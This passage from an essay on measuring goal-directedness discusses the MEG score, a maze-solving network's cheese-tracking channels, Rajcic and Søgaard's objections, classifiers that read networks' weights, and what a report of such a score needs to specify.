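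An earlier paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), found a stronger causal link in a much smaller network, which had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, much as π0.5 may reach for an object's old place. In one layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese. When the experimenters replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single value in one channel often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. These channels therefore represent a target that partly determines where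 the network goes.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections use variants of the mouse example.

In one variant, there is no cheese, so every path is equally good. MEG therefore gives zero both to a mouse searching for cheese and to one wandering at random. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest score possible in this situation. But MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of evidence for a goal, so a score of zero does not show that the goal is absent. An experimenter can supply the missing object, as with the cat at the empty mousehole.

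In another variant, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that MacDermott and colleagues' result about goals beyond a system's influence covers this case, because that depends on what "affecting" the utility means. If the only outcome that counts is being in the black hole, all policies earn the same utility, so the reasoning behind the result applies and the score is zero. If the observer also counts how soon the mouse arrives, the mouse's choices may affect the utility, and the score can be positive. The objection therefore shows that the score depends on how the observer defines the outcome, but not that the score is ill-defined once the observer has defined it.

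It is harder to determine the *grain* of the goal, or how specific it is. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or anything that relieves hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. Each added detail produces another candidate goal, and no finite set of trials can distinguish all the candidates.

A score can distinguish between some candidate goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a grid where the rewarded region covered between one and four squares. As the region grew from one square to three, the score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies could succeed and success was weaker evidence that a policy was pursuing that goal. When they searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policies headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower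 goal than the official one predicted their movements better. Someone who wants to know whether a mouse would accept a different cheese needs trials with different cheeses, but does not need to settle every other question about its goal.

One objection to probes, known as multiple realisation, is that two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. To show the problem in practice, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clusters of points. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough examples to judge, both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the result may be due to the classifiers, but argue that the deeper reason is that weights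 do not encode goals directly.

Other experiments make the first explanation more likely. Different weights can compute the same function. For example, multiplying by 2 and then by 3 has the same effect as multiplying by −1 and then by −6. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) notes that reordering the neurons in larger networks also leaves the function unchanged, and that standard classifiers do not explicitly allow for this. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) used the weights of small add-ons to an image generator to try to identify which facial features were in the add-ons' training images. One standard classifier scored 51.6 on the raw weights, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. After they converted equivalent sets of weights to a common form, their own classifier scored 89.6.

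Sometimes a network's raw weights are enough to identify the machine it imitates. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, used networks that each imitated one of five simple machines, and a classifier identified the right machine from the weights every time. With a set of 100 more complicated machines, it was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, found that even a small subset of a network's weights can reveal a good deal about how it was trained.

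These results concern tasks and training data, so none of them shows that weights reveal goals. Rajcic and Søgaard's own test does not concern goals either. Their networks sort points and do not act on anything, so by the feedback criterion they have no goals for a classifier to detect. Even if goals could not be read from weights, there could still be an objective fact about them. Whether a clock keeps good time is an objective matter, even though clocks run on pendulums, springs or quartz crystals and have no single part in common. The test on raw weights also did not examine network activity, where Mini and colleagues found a target.

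Rajcic and Søgaard have a better argument that does not depend on this test. A score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and the observer chooses the model. The system therefore has no single score that holds however it is described. As with the control criteria, though, two observers who make the same choices can still get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings, which may not include interacting systems. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

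### What to report with a score

For another observer to reproduce a score, the report has to specify:

- **The system.** This includes its boundary, the actions available to it, and whether it is still learning.
- **The goal.** The report should define the outcomes, say how finely it divides them, and state whether the observer fixed the goal in advance or searched a class of goals for the best fit.
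- **The rival explanation.** It may be pure chance or a class of reactive rules, and any prior probabilities belong here too.
- **The trials.** The observer has to list the starting positions and disturbances, how often each occurred, and which trials they excluded.
- **The calculation.** The formula, the unit, the number of decisions and the margin of error all affect how to read the result.

Researchers who base a claim on a probe also need to report which layer the probe read and when, the probe's type and training data, and the effect of changing the activations it read.

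For the can-sorting arm, a complete statement might be: "In each of 200 trials, the frozen policy, with its arm and camera, chose to move left or right. The can was on each side in half the trials, and the arm moved towards it in 160. Its MEG with respect to reaching the can was 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, using natural logarithms and a uniform guess as the baseline, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.28." A second observer could repeat this test on the same arm and expect a similar figure.
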